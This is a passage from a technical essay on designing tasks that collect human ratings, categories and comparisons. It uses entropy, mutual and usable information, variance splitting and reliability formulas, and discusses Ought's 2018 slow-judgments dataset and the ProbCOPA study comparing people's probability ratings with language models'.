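# Designing tasks that get informative answers from people: ratings, categories, comparisons and free text

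## What makes a human answer informative

Many predictive models learn from human judgments. A film site asks its members to rate films with stars and predicts how they would rate others. A chatbot company shows people two replies, asks which is better, and uses the answers to train a model that scores new replies. In each case, people judge *items* (a film, a pair of replies, a claim in a politician's speech) using a *response format*, the form of answer that the task designer has chosen in advance: yes or no, one category out of several, a number on a scale, a choice between two items, or free text.

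A designer can observe only a person's answer, not their *latent judgment*, which is the opinion or degree of belief they hold before fitting it to the answer format. Someone who finds a claim slightly doubtful and someone who is certain it is false may both click "no", and no model can recover the difference from the click alone. Offering more options is the obvious remedy. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) found the probabilities that people chose from 20 options "low in information content", but warned that richer answers would make the modelling harder.

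Three quantities from information theory make this trade-off precise: entropy, mutual information and usable information. All three are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

### Entropy: how spread out the answers are

Claude Shannon defined entropy in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If a fraction p(a) of the answers falls on option a, the entropy of the answers A is

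H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Suppose half the answers fall on one option, a quarter on another and an eighth on each of two others. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. A yes/no question that splits people evenly has an entropy of 1 bit, but if nine people in ten answer "yes", the entropy drops to 0.47 bits.

Entropy is zero when everybody gives the same answer. It reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when people use all n options equally often, and this maximum is the capacity of the scale. A 20-option scale can hold log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits per answer, and a slider from 0 to 100 can hold log₂ 101 = 6.66. People seldom use the full capacity. If their answers spread evenly over only four of the 20 options, each answer holds at most 2 bits of information about anything, the same as on a four-option scale.

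High entropy, however, does not mean that the answers are good. If people ignored the items and clicked at random among all 20 options, their answers would have the highest possible entropy, 4.32 bits, but contain no information about the items. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a similar example with images. Uniformly shuffled pixels have high entropy, but a model trained on them learns no complex features because they contain nothing to predict.

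A milder version of the problem is more likely in practice. If items come in four equally common kinds, each with a different correct option, and people always pick the correct one, the entropy of the answers is 2 bits, all of it about the items. If a fifth of the answers come from random clickers instead, the entropy rises to 2.95 bits, because the clickers also choose the 16 options that nobody used before. But the information the answers give about the kind of item falls to 1.45 bits. A designer who chose between formats by entropy alone would therefore prefer the contaminated data.

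### Mutual information: what the answers are about

The 1.45 in that example is a mutual information. For answers A and a target T,

I(A;T) = H(A) − H(A|T)

The last term, the conditional entropy, measures how much the answers still vary when T is fixed. In the example, answers to items of a single kind still have an entropy of 1.51 bits because of the clickers. Subtracting this from 2.95 gives 1.45 bits when the unrounded values are used. The difference also equals H(T) − H(T|A), the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the target. It is zero only if the answer and the target are independent.

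Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and people label each one true or false with 80% accuracy for both true and false claims. One label then carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about whether the claim is true. At 90% accuracy it carries 0.53 bits, and at 50% it carries none.

An answer's entropy means little until the designer decides what the answer should be informative about. If one rater gives every item four stars and another gives every item two, their pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit, but that bit only identifies the rater. However fine the scale, an answer can't carry more than 1 bit about whether a claim is true or false. It may carry much more about the person's underlying judgment, because people can believe a claim to many different degrees. A finer scale may therefore be worth more to a designer who wants to predict people's judgments than to one who only wants to know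 which claims are true.

Film ratings illustrate the gap between how much information an answer can carry and how much it does carry. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) estimates the mutual information between a rating and the viewer's preference. Because the preference can't be observed, the paper uses two ratings of the same film by the same person. If the preference stays the same and the two ratings are independent given that preference, the information they share is a lower bound on what either carries about the preference. Using data from an earlier experiment, the paper reports 0.423 bits for a two-point scale, 0.825 for a six-point scale and 0.813 for a ten-point scale. Ratings on these scales can carry at most 1, 2.58 and 3.32 bits, respectively.

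These figures are lower bounds, so they may exaggerate the shortfall. However, a person who remembers the first rating and repeats it breaks the independence assumption, which can push the estimate up. Still, going from six points to ten added 0.74 bits of capacity without visibly increasing the information.

### The Gaussian case

When both the latent judgment and the answer are roughly bell-shaped, a single number, their correlation r, fixes the mutual information. Suppose the latent judgments vary across items with variance σ², and the answer is the judgment plus independent normal noise. Once the answer is in, the variance that remains in the judgment is (1 − r²)σ². The entropy of a normal variable is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, and subtracting the entropy after the answer from the entropy before it leaves

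I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

In *Estimating Mutual Information*, Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger give the same formula in natural logarithms and test their estimators against this known exact result.

| Correlation r between answer and latent judgment | Bits per answer | Equivalent number of noiseless, equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.3 |
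| 0.95 | 1.68 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 7.1 |

The right-hand column converts bits back into options by raising two to the number of bits. An answer that correlates at 0.9 with what the person thinks, which most designers would be glad to have, carries slightly more information than an error-free choice between two options. A 101-point slider can record up to 6.66 bits, but by the formula, an answer would have to correlate at about 0.99995 with what the person thinks to carry that much.

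Reducing noise therefore often helps more than adding steps. One way to reduce it is to ask more people. If four people share a latent judgment of an item and make independent errors, and each answer alone correlates with the judgment at 0.7, the average of the four carries 1.14 bits, nearly as much as one answer at 0.9. Real raters also hold different judgments, which contributes to the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach.

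The formula is exact only if the answer and the judgment are jointly normal, which they are not when answers cluster at the end of a scale. Correlation can also miss a dependence completely. For example, strong supporters and strong opponents of a policy may both say they care about it "a great deal". The correlation between that answer and their opinion of the policy could then be zero, and the formula would give zero bits, even though the answer separates people with strong opinions from people with weak ones.

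Without the formula, the designer has to estimate mutual information from counts, usually by sorting answers and targets into bins. Kraskov and his co-authors warn that such estimates have systematic errors, partly because they use observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. A binned estimate cannot fall below zero, so chance patterns in a small sample will nearly always make random answers look somewhat informative. A table with more cells leaves more room for such patterns, which gives fine scales an undeserved advantage.

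### Usable information: what a model can extract

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. If someone encrypts the text of film reviews that are each labelled thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the mutual information between text and label stays the same, because unlimited computation could undo the encryption. But any classifier that a designer can train could only guess the label.

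Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, dealt with this by putting the observer into the definition. They begin with a predictive family V, the set of models that the observer may use: all logistic regressions on certain features, say, or all fine-tuned versions of one language model. Each model f in V assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, either with the input X or with an empty input ∅. Then

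H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) that a model in V can reach

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that a model in V can reach

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The averaged term is the log loss. A model that gave the actual answer a probability of 25% has a loss of 2 bits. Usable information is the drop in this loss when the model gets the input. Xu and colleagues require every model in the family to have a counterpart that ignores the input, so the drop is never negative. If V contains all possible functions, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed error variance, it reduces to explained variance, the unnormalised form of R².

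A small example shows the dependence on V. Suppose raters approve of replies that match the question's formality and disapprove of mismatches, with all four combinations of formal and casual equally common. A logistic regression that receives the two formalities as separate inputs can extract nothing, since neither predicts approval by itself and the model can only add their effects. A four-row lookup table extracts the full bit. The logistic regression does too if it gets a third input that records whether the two match, although that input contains no new information in Shannon's sense. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, states that a transformation of the input can only make existing information more usable.

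This applies to rich answers, such as long written comments used to predict an item's quality. Coding the comments into five categories discards Shannon information, but it may increase the usable information for a simple model that can't use the raw text. For a strong language model, the same coding may only reduce the usable information. The direction of the arrow in I_V(X→Y) also matters, because predicting a comment from an item is a different problem from predicting an item's quality from a comment, and the usable information generally differs between them.

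Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned the definition into a practical method. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the items and their labels, and another on the same labels with an empty string in place of every item. The difference between the two copies' log losses on held-out data estimates the usable information. They applied the method to SNLI and MultiNLI, two datasets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For BERT, a widely used language model, SNLI contained significantly more usable information than MultiNLI, which draws its sentences from a wider range of genres.

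The same calculation works for single answers. If the model without the item gives a person's answer a probability of 25% and the model with the item gives it 50%, that answer contributes 1 bit. If the item lowers the probability to 5%, the answer contributes −2.3 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues inspected the lowest-scoring examples in SNLI and in a dataset of grammaticality judgments, and found that some were mislabeled. A designer can use such a list to find careless answers, though it will also include unusual but sincere opinions. Overfitting distorts the estimate sooner than it reduces accuracy. After ten passes through the SNLI training data, usable information was at its lowest for all four models Ethayarajh and colleagues tested, while accuracy had fallen only slightly, because the models gave correct labels lower probabilities well before they began to predict wrong ones.

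Under these definitions, the usable information in an answer is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), where X is the item, Y is the person's answer, and the two terms are a model's loss without and with the item. A richer format usually raises the first term, but it helps only if the second, which reflects how hard the answers are to model, rises by less. In an invented example, a model's loss on a yes/no format is 1.0 bit without the item and 0.8 with it, so 0.2 bits are usable. With 20 options the losses are 3.5 and 3.4, so only 0.1 bits are usable despite the much higher entropy. A better model might lower the 3.4 to 2.9, which would put the 20-option format ahead with 0.6 usable bits. But some of those bits might reflect habits of scale use that the designer doesn't care about, so a fair comparison would measure both formats against a common target.

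Free text can carry more information than any other type of answer, though most of it concerns choice of words. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant, which works out to about 2.4 bits per character, or some 475 bits for a 200-character comment. The true figure is lower because his estimate left out regularities beyond about eight letters, but it would still be far more than any rating scale can hold.

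Limited data adds to the difficulty. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate of usable information from N examples differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R measures the flexibility of the model family and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. B limits how large the model's log-probabilities can get, and it makes the bound depend on the response format. Any distribution over n options gives at least one of them a probability of 1/n or less, so B is at least ln n, which is 0.69 for a yes/no answer and 3.00 for a 20-option scale. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and actual errors may be far smaller. But if B takes its smallest possible value in both formats, the 20-option scale needs almost 19 times as many answers to make the bound's second term as small as it is for yes/no answers.

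## The 2018 slow-judgments dataset and why its answers carried little information

The finding that 20-option probabilities held little information came out of a project by Evans and colleagues to predict *slow judgments*, which people make after minutes or hours of thought or research. The team came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and from Ought, a new non-profit whose mission, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, was to "leverage machine learning to help people think".

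Slow judgments are expensive to collect. A single one could take five hours, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought's web page for the project. But a system that learns only from quick reactions may learn the wrong thing. For example, a student may find a video lecture useful after watching 30 seconds of it, then find it full of errors after tracking down its sources. The team therefore planned to collect many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and to train a model on both to predict the slow ones. They also had AI safety in mind, since an AI system that imitates human decisions is only promising if it imitates carefully considered ones.

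### Two tasks, three time limits

No existing dataset recorded both a person's quick guess and the same person's considered answer, so the team built two tasks. In the first, Fermi, people used back-of-the-envelope estimates to judge whether one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. One question asked whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Another asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15,000,000. In the second task, Politifact, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The team treated the verdicts of professional fact-checkers at the website PolitiFact as the truth.

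Each user answered each question three times. On Fermi they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 seconds in which they could change it, and then another 180. On Politifact the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Users could stop early, so a "slow" answer to a very easy or very hard question might take only half a minute.

Users answered by choosing one of 20 probabilities that the statement was true. Their goal was to minimise the mean squared error between their answers and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Answering 80% for a true statement gives an error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while answering 50% gives an error of 0.25 whether the statement is true or false. Under this rule, people do best on average by reporting what they believe.

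The team had tried a similar design on paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with 500 questions and 250 people per task and four time limits instead of three. Evans reports 37,562 responses in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides of a 2017 workshop talk. Even the quickest answers held some information. Their average fell on the correct side for 59% of Fermi questions, compared with 79% for the slowest answers. On Politifact the figures were 56% and 65%. But answers also moved to the ends of the scale, with most Fermi answers at 50% after five seconds and at 0% or 100% after 320 seconds. On Politifact, confidence grew faster than accuracy, so the squared error tended to rise as people got more time.

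Evans and colleagues found it hard to design a payment scheme that would stop workers from answering 50% to everything or looking up the Fermi answers. For the main experiment, they instead recruited volunteers through social media. The volunteers used a web app called ThinkAgain, where Ought offered them feedback on their accuracy and calibration (whether the things they called 90% likely turned out to be true about 90% of the time).

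| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Users | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Median questions per user | 5 | 5 |
| Average slow judgments per question | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The last row follows from the totals, because a third of the judgments were slow. It shows that the volunteers' answers were spread thinly across the questions. In the pilot, an average of 11 people had answered each Fermi question and seven had answered each Politifact statement.

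### What the models could predict

The team tested each model by holding back some of the slow judgments and having the model predict them from the rest of the data. For each held-back judgment, they also removed the same user's medium answer to that question and, four times out of five, the fast answer. The model therefore had to rely mostly on other people's answers to the question and the user's answers to other questions. The team again used mean squared error, this time between the prediction and the user's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

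| Prediction | Politifact | Fermi |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best model | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| The average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The best model on both tasks was a hierarchical linear regression that pooled all the answers to a question and ignored who gave them and what the question was about. Compared with always guessing 50%, it cut the error by 10% on Politifact and by 29% on Fermi. More elaborate models did worse. A neural network that learned a representation of every user and every question had an error of 0.130 on Politifact and 0.136 on Fermi, hardly better than always guessing 50%.

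The last two rows come from models that were given the correct answers. One of them predicted that every user would be certain and right, and it did much worse than a constant prediction of 50%. Because its predictions were the correct answers, its error is also the users' own squared error against the truth. A user who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The Politifact users, who had up to eight minutes and a search engine, scored 0.242. They were right more often than not, but their confident mistakes cancelled nearly all of the gain from their correct answers.

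The other model was told whether each statement was true or false, and it predicted the average answer that users gave to statements of that kind. On Politifact it beat every model that lacked this information, so a system that could check the statements itself would have predicted people's answers better. On Fermi, however, the hierarchical regression beat it, by 0.098 to 0.111. Other people's answers must therefore contain information that the correct answer doesn't, perhaps about which questions are hard or misleading.

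The team then hid most of the slow judgments from the training data, to imitate a designer who can collect only a few. With slow answers left for 3% of the question-user pairs, the best error on Politifact rose only from 0.123 to 0.127. The models had learned so little from the full set that hiding most of the slow judgments made little difference. In a better dataset, such a small rise would be encouraging for anyone who wants to replace slow judgments with fast ones.

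### The diagnosis

Evans and colleagues attributed the low information content to how people used the scale. Users answered the many easy questions with 95–100% confidence and the very difficult ones with 50–55%. They also seldom favored the wrong answer, so their slow answers to true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%.

On an easy question, everyone gives nearly the same answer, so the answers can't be used to tell how people differ. The same is true of a very hard question, where everyone reports not knowing. Squared error worsens the problem because it treats 95% and 99% as almost the same, whereas log-odds would make the difference between them larger.

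The narrow range of answers left little variance for a model to explain. A uniform distribution of width w has variance w²/12, so answers spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 0.083, while answers spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0 have a variance of 0.013, less than a sixth as much. A model that predicted 0.8 for every true statement would have a mean squared error of 0.013, and learning about users or questions could reduce that error by at most 0.013. The loss looks milder in bits, because the range holds about eight of the 20 options and an even spread over it has an entropy of 3 bits instead of 4.32.

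The errors in the table, however, are too large for answers that stay in this range. The model that predicted the average answer given the truth had an error equal to the variance among answers to statements with the same truth value. That error was 0.11 on both tasks, but values between 0.6 and 1.0 have a variance of at most 0.04, which occurs when half of them lie at each end.

It is possible to work out roughly what the answers looked like. Let g be the probability that a user gave to the correct side, which is the answer itself for a true statement and one minus the answer for a false one. The error of always guessing 50% is the average of (g − 0.5)², and the error of predicting the truth with full confidence is the average of (1 − g)². Expanding both squares and subtracting gives

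average g = 0.75 + (error of always 50%) − (error of predicting the truth)

This comes to 0.67 for Fermi and just under 0.65 for Politifact. The same two errors also imply that at least one slow answer in seven on Fermi, and one in six on Politifact, gave the correct side less than 60%. The expression (g − 0.6)(g − 1)/0.6 is at most 1 when g is below 0.6 and at most 0 when g is between 0.6 and 1, so its average can't exceed the share of answers below 0.6. That average is 0.14 for Fermi and 0.17 for Politifact. The actual shares must be higher unless every answer below 60% gave the correct side 0%.

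Most answers may still have fallen between 60% and 100%, as the diagnosis states, but the exceptions have a large effect on squared error. When the average is 0.67, an answer that gives the correct side 80% contributes 0.02, and one that gives it 0% contributes 0.45. To predict slow answers well, a model would have had to predict which people would be confidently wrong about which questions.

### How far low information explains the result

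Evans and colleagues also report that fast and slow answers were more alike than they had hoped, partly because people who were confident after a few seconds rarely changed their minds. This similarity makes the dataset a poor test of predicting slow judgments from fast ones, but the problem would arise with any response format.

Differences between users were also hard to tell from noise. The team ranked users by their accuracy on a random half of their answers, then checked their accuracy on the other half. They couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of users were all equally accurate. The check was weak because it included users with as few as six judgments, which left only three in each half. Methods that predict one person's answers from those of similar people have little information to use if nobody can tell which people are similar.

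The questions varied a good deal in difficulty, but each task had fewer than 2,500 of them, so models couldn't learn to recognise a hard question from its wording. There were still too many questions for so few volunteers. Politifact statements averaged 1.5 slow answers each, so about half of them, or more, had only one respondent. When the team held back that person's slow answer, models had no one else's answer to the statement to learn from.

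No experiment separated the effects of these faults from those of the answers' low information content. The two tasks allow a rough comparison, because they used the same 20 options and their answers varied by almost the same amount (0.137 and 0.138 around 50%, and 0.112 and 0.111 given the truth). Yet the best model reduced the error nearly three times as much on Fermi as on Politifact. The response format can't explain that difference, but the number of answers per question or the subject matter might.

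The answers were also widely spread overall. Their average squared distance from 50% was larger than the 0.083 that an even spread over the scale would give, so the models had plenty of variation to predict. The technical report gives no estimate of the noise ceiling, so it is unknown how much of this variation was predictable.

Weak algorithms are a less likely explanation. According to Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), team members Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath tried to predict users' slow judgments by hand from the judgments in the training data. They did about as well as a simple model and found the task very challenging. Ought took this as some evidence that the dataset held no interesting patterns that people could easily notice but algorithms could not. The exercise can't show why the patterns were missing, because either uninformative answers or too few answers would have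 made the judgments hard to predict.

Later evidence suggests that changing the number of steps on the scale would not have made answers to the Politifact task more informative. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers judged 120 PolitiFact statements and 60 statements by Australian politicians. Some workers used three levels of truthfulness, others the six levels of PolitiFact's own verdicts, and others a slider from 0 to 100. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale, using a search engine that left out the fact-checkers' pages. Individual workers agreed little with each other on any of the scales, and the choice of scale did not affect the quality of the judgments. However, Roitero and colleagues mainly studied how well the workers' combined answers matched the experts' verdicts, rather than trying to predict what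 each worker thought.

The answers' low information therefore plausibly explains part of the result, but probably not the largest part for Politifact, where thin coverage alone would have kept most models close to a constant guess. The two faults also make each other worse, because a designer needs more answers per question when each answer carries less information.

### The proposed remedies and their price

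Evans and colleagues propose richer answers: a number on an open scale, a choice among many categories, or a text such as a film review. In the Fermi task, for example, two people asked how likely it is that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg will both answer 0% if they are certain it weighs more, even if one thinks it weighs 80,000 kg and the other 300,000 kg. If the task asked for the weight itself, their answers would differ, and each would show how far off the person was and in which direction.

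Their other proposal is to ask questions that have no objective truth. A reviewer of a non-fiction book considers whether it gets the facts right and whether they personally learned anything from it. Well-informed people can permanently disagree about how much they learned, so more time to think need not push everyone towards the same end of the scale. The team had started a task of this kind, in which researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Evans had also listed a task in which people would say which of two things is better.

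To fix the remaining faults, they suggest choosing questions that need more research and where each extra bit of research helps, adding practice questions, getting more answers from each user, and collecting mostly fast judgments on a far larger set of questions. A designer could make all these changes and keep the 20-option scale.

The project tried none of the remedies. Three days after the date on the technical report, Ought wrote that it had "invested a large amount of labor for relatively little scientific gain", including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time. Ought put further work on hold until it could use data from its other main project, factored cognition, which splits difficult questions into small pieces for people who don't see the whole. Judgments about politics and whales were only stand-ins for the judgments Ought cared about, and lessons from them might not have applied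 to those.

The drawback is that modelling becomes harder, as Evans and colleagues warned. They already had difficulty modelling single probabilities, because the language models they trained on their small dataset overfitted. This is less of an obstacle now, and in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small language models answer Fermi questions themselves.

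## Running a pilot and choosing the questions

A few hundred answers can reveal most of the faults that spoiled the slow-judgments data, provided that several people answer each item and some of them answer the same item again later. If five people answer each of 100 items and give a fifth of their answers twice, the pilot takes 600 answers.

The designer should plot these answers before calculating anything. A histogram of all the answers shows whether people use the whole scale, but three peaks in it may mean either that there are three kinds of items or that three groups of people disagree about every item. A small histogram for each item distinguishes these cases. Plotting each person's second answer to an item against their first shows how consistent people are.

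### Splitting the variance

If the answers are numbers, the designer can treat each one as a sum:

answer = overall mean + item + person + person-by-item + residual

The item part is how far people in general place this item above or below the average item. The person part is how high this person's answers tend to be across all items. The person-by-item part is this person's particular opinion of this item, and the residual is whatever changes when they answer the same item again.

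Two answers vary together only because of the parts they share, so the designer can work out the size of each part by comparing different pairs of answers. In this invented example, the total variance is 1.

| Pair of answers | Parts they share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, same item | Item | 0.20 |
| Same person, different items | Person | 0.15 |
| Same person, same item, asked twice | Item, person, person-by-item | 0.70 |

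Items therefore explain 20% of the variance and people 15%. The person-by-item part is 0.70 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.35, and the residual is the remaining 0.30. Most analysts fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates all four parts together and can handle missing answers.

If each item gets only one answer, the designer can't fill in the first and third rows. The answers may vary because the items differ, because people disagree about them, or because everyone answers half at random. Asking several people about each item shows how much of the variation comes from the items, but it doesn't separate real disagreement from noise. When one person gives a reply 80 points and another gives it 20, they might hold different opinions, or one of them might have been careless. The designer can find out which is more common only by asking the same people about the same items again. The answer affects what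 to do next, because averaging more answers reduces noise but also hides sincere disagreement that a model of individual people should predict.

The person part is hard to interpret even with repeats, because someone who rates every voice as attractive may find them all attractive or may just favour the upper half of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore counts only the person-by-item part as evidence of individual taste.

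The mix of shared judgement, stable personal opinion and noise can vary a lot from one question to another. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated the same faces twice. Their ratings of gender correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. If all raters' answers vary by about the same amount, 79% of the variance in one person's gender ratings is shared with others, 8% is stable personal opinion and 13% is noise. For dominance, the shares are 37%, 25% and 38%. More careful raters would reduce the noise in the dominance ratings, but they would still disagree because their opinions differ.

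Repeating questions takes time and money, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out. Memory of the first answer can also make noise look like stable opinion, as with the repeated film ratings. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* estimates that memory contributes little to repeated ratings of an image's beauty, but says it could matter more in other tasks.

Repeating items after a long delay and in reversed order makes it harder for people to remember their first answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again this way. They also rated pairs of identical responses as an attention check. Their second ratings differed from the first by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Ratings by different people correlated at 0.69 for form but only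 0.45 for meaning. Since annotators were fairly consistent with themselves, much of their disagreement about meaning was probably real. However, the small changes are weaker evidence of consistency if most ratings fell on two or three neighbouring points.

### Reliability and the noise ceiling

For a designer who wants to know about items, the reliability of a single answer is the share of its variance that comes from the item. Call it r. Averaging the answers of k different people leaves the item part as it was and divides everything else by k, so the reliability of the average is

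R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. In the example, r is 0.2, so averaging five people gives a reliability of 5(0.2)/(1 + 4(0.2)) = 0.56. A reliability of 0.8 would take 16 people per item, and 0.9 would take 36. If the same five people answer every item, their personal levels shift all the averages equally, so they don't affect comparisons between items, and the reliability rises from 0.56 to 0.61.

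In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of 13 had 0.95. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings for every pair, and the averages from the two sets agreed at 0.94. Even with only two ratings per pair, the formula predicted reliability well for any number of ratings from one to 13. A pilot can therefore show how many people the main collection needs.

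Average ratings can be reliable even when individuals agree only weakly. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two random halves of the participants gave images average beauty ratings that correlated at 0.976, but a single participant's ratings correlated with those of the others at only about 0.40. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of both the averages and the individual ratings.

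Categories have no variance to split, so they need other measures. Wong and Paritosh know of no formula for the reliability of a majority vote, but a designer can collect the votes twice and measure how well the two sets of majorities agree. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) sorts agreement measures by type of task and discusses how unequal category sizes and missing answers affect them. It recommends reporting confidence intervals and looking at which answers people disagree on.

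The variance shares also give the noise ceiling. In the example, a model given only the item can explain at most 20% of the variance in single answers, so one that explains 15% has captured three-quarters of what is possible. For averages of five answers, the same model's ceiling is 56%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75. The ceiling for single answers rises to 35% if the model is also given how high each person's answers usually are, and to 70% if it is given each person's opinion of each item.

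The last check is whether a simple model predicts answers better than a constant guess. The constant should be the average answer in the pilot, not the middle of the scale, or a model could appear to succeed just by learning that answers average 70%. An obvious model to try predicts each person's answer to an item from the average of the other four people's answers.

In the example, this model does no better than the constant guess, even though the answers contain information about the items. Its squared error is 0.8 from everything that isn't due to the item, plus 0.8/4 = 0.2 from noise in the average of four answers, which gives the same total of 1.0. Moving each prediction halfway towards the overall mean lowers the error to 0.9. With only one other answer per item, the error would still be 0.96 after the best adjustment of this kind. A designer should therefore shrink the model's predictions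 towards the mean before concluding that the answers are uninformative.

### More items or more answers per item

The pilot needs several answers per item, but the main collection may not. Suppose a designer wants only an overall average, such as how good people find a chatbot's replies. With N items and K answers to each, all from different people, the variance of that average is

item variance / N + remaining variance / (NK)

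With a fixed total of B answers, this comes to (0.2K + 0.8)/B in the example. It is lowest with one answer per item (K = 1) and 1.8 times as large with five. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a matching result for ranking AI systems. Studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than studies that collected the same number of ratings on half as many documents.

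*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for tests of whether one model outperforms another. In simulations based on real datasets, as many as 100 answers per item could give more reproducible results than fewer answers on more items. The choice of metric accounts for some of this conflict. On two datasets in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), metrics sensitive to how answers are distributed needed only 1,000 answers in total to detect a difference, provided each item had 40 to 100 of them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also concludes from recent work that the best split between items and answers per item depends on the objective. A designer who wants to predict how people disagree about an item needs many answers to it, while one who wants an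 average across items should usually add more items.

### ProbCOPA as a model design

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCOPA, a dataset whose design suits a pilot in most respects. In each item, people read a premise and rate how likely a possible consequence is. Given a drought in the region, for example, one item is about the crops perishing and another is about the water becoming contaminated. The team made the 210 items by splitting 105 questions from an older test in which people picked the more plausible of two consequences. Both consequences had to be at least slightly plausible, so the items avoid the extremes of the slow-judgments questions.

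The team recruited 328 English speakers, each of whom rated up to 30 items on a slider from 0 to 100. Participants first worked through five examples with feedback, and the team dropped anyone who failed more than one of five attention checks. That left 25 to 30 answers per item, with a median of 28.

To test whether the answers were reproducible, the team gave 30 of the items to 30 new people and then, with slightly different wording, to another 30 people. The average ratings had rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 with the originals. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse suggests that items explain between half and two-thirds of the variance in single answers. This estimate is rough because it uses only 30 items, but it is far above the 20% in the example.

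The answers to all items together form three peaks, at the bottom, middle and top of the slider, with many answers in between. But when the 210 items were tested individually, none showed statistical evidence of more than one peak. People differed by degree and did not split into opposed camps. If they had, the mean would describe nobody's opinion. Kamath and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset for averaging only two or three answers to items that can split people into camps.

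People disagreed most about items with ratings near the middle. They never closely agreed that an item was moderately likely, so an average of 50 always came from a wide range of answers. Part of this pattern may come from the slider, which leaves less room for disagreement near its ends. People also took slightly longer on items with more disagreement, with a correlation of 0.31. Kamath and colleagues take this as a sign that the disagreement reflects difficulty and not noise, but people who hesitate over a hard item may also answer it more randomly. Nobody rated the same item twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement is noise. A designer who copies ProbCOPA should have people rate some items twice to measure this.

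The team also collected 30 ratings of every item from each of eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The models rarely gave ratings near the middle. They came close to human answers on very likely and very unlikely consequences but not on those in between, whereas the new groups of people matched the original answers about equally well across the whole range. That match between groups of people serves as a noise ceiling, and no model reached it. Combining all eight models' answers gave a closer match to the human answers, but it was still below the ceiling.

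The models' answers also varied too little. Gemini 3 showed less variation than people on every item. When the team raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, models often produced endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. Asking models to adopt different personas had little effect, and more reasoning effort never changed the typical rating significantly. Piloting these questions on the models would have led a designer to expect extreme answers and little disagreement. Newer models may do better, but until someone shows this, pilots need human participants.

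### How much a yes/no answer reveals

Once the pilot shows how people answer each question, the designer can decide which questions to keep. For yes/no questions, Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down an unknown quantity. Let θ be the log-odds of a "yes", so that the probability of a "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the log-likelihood of an answer is

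yθ − ln(1 + e^θ)

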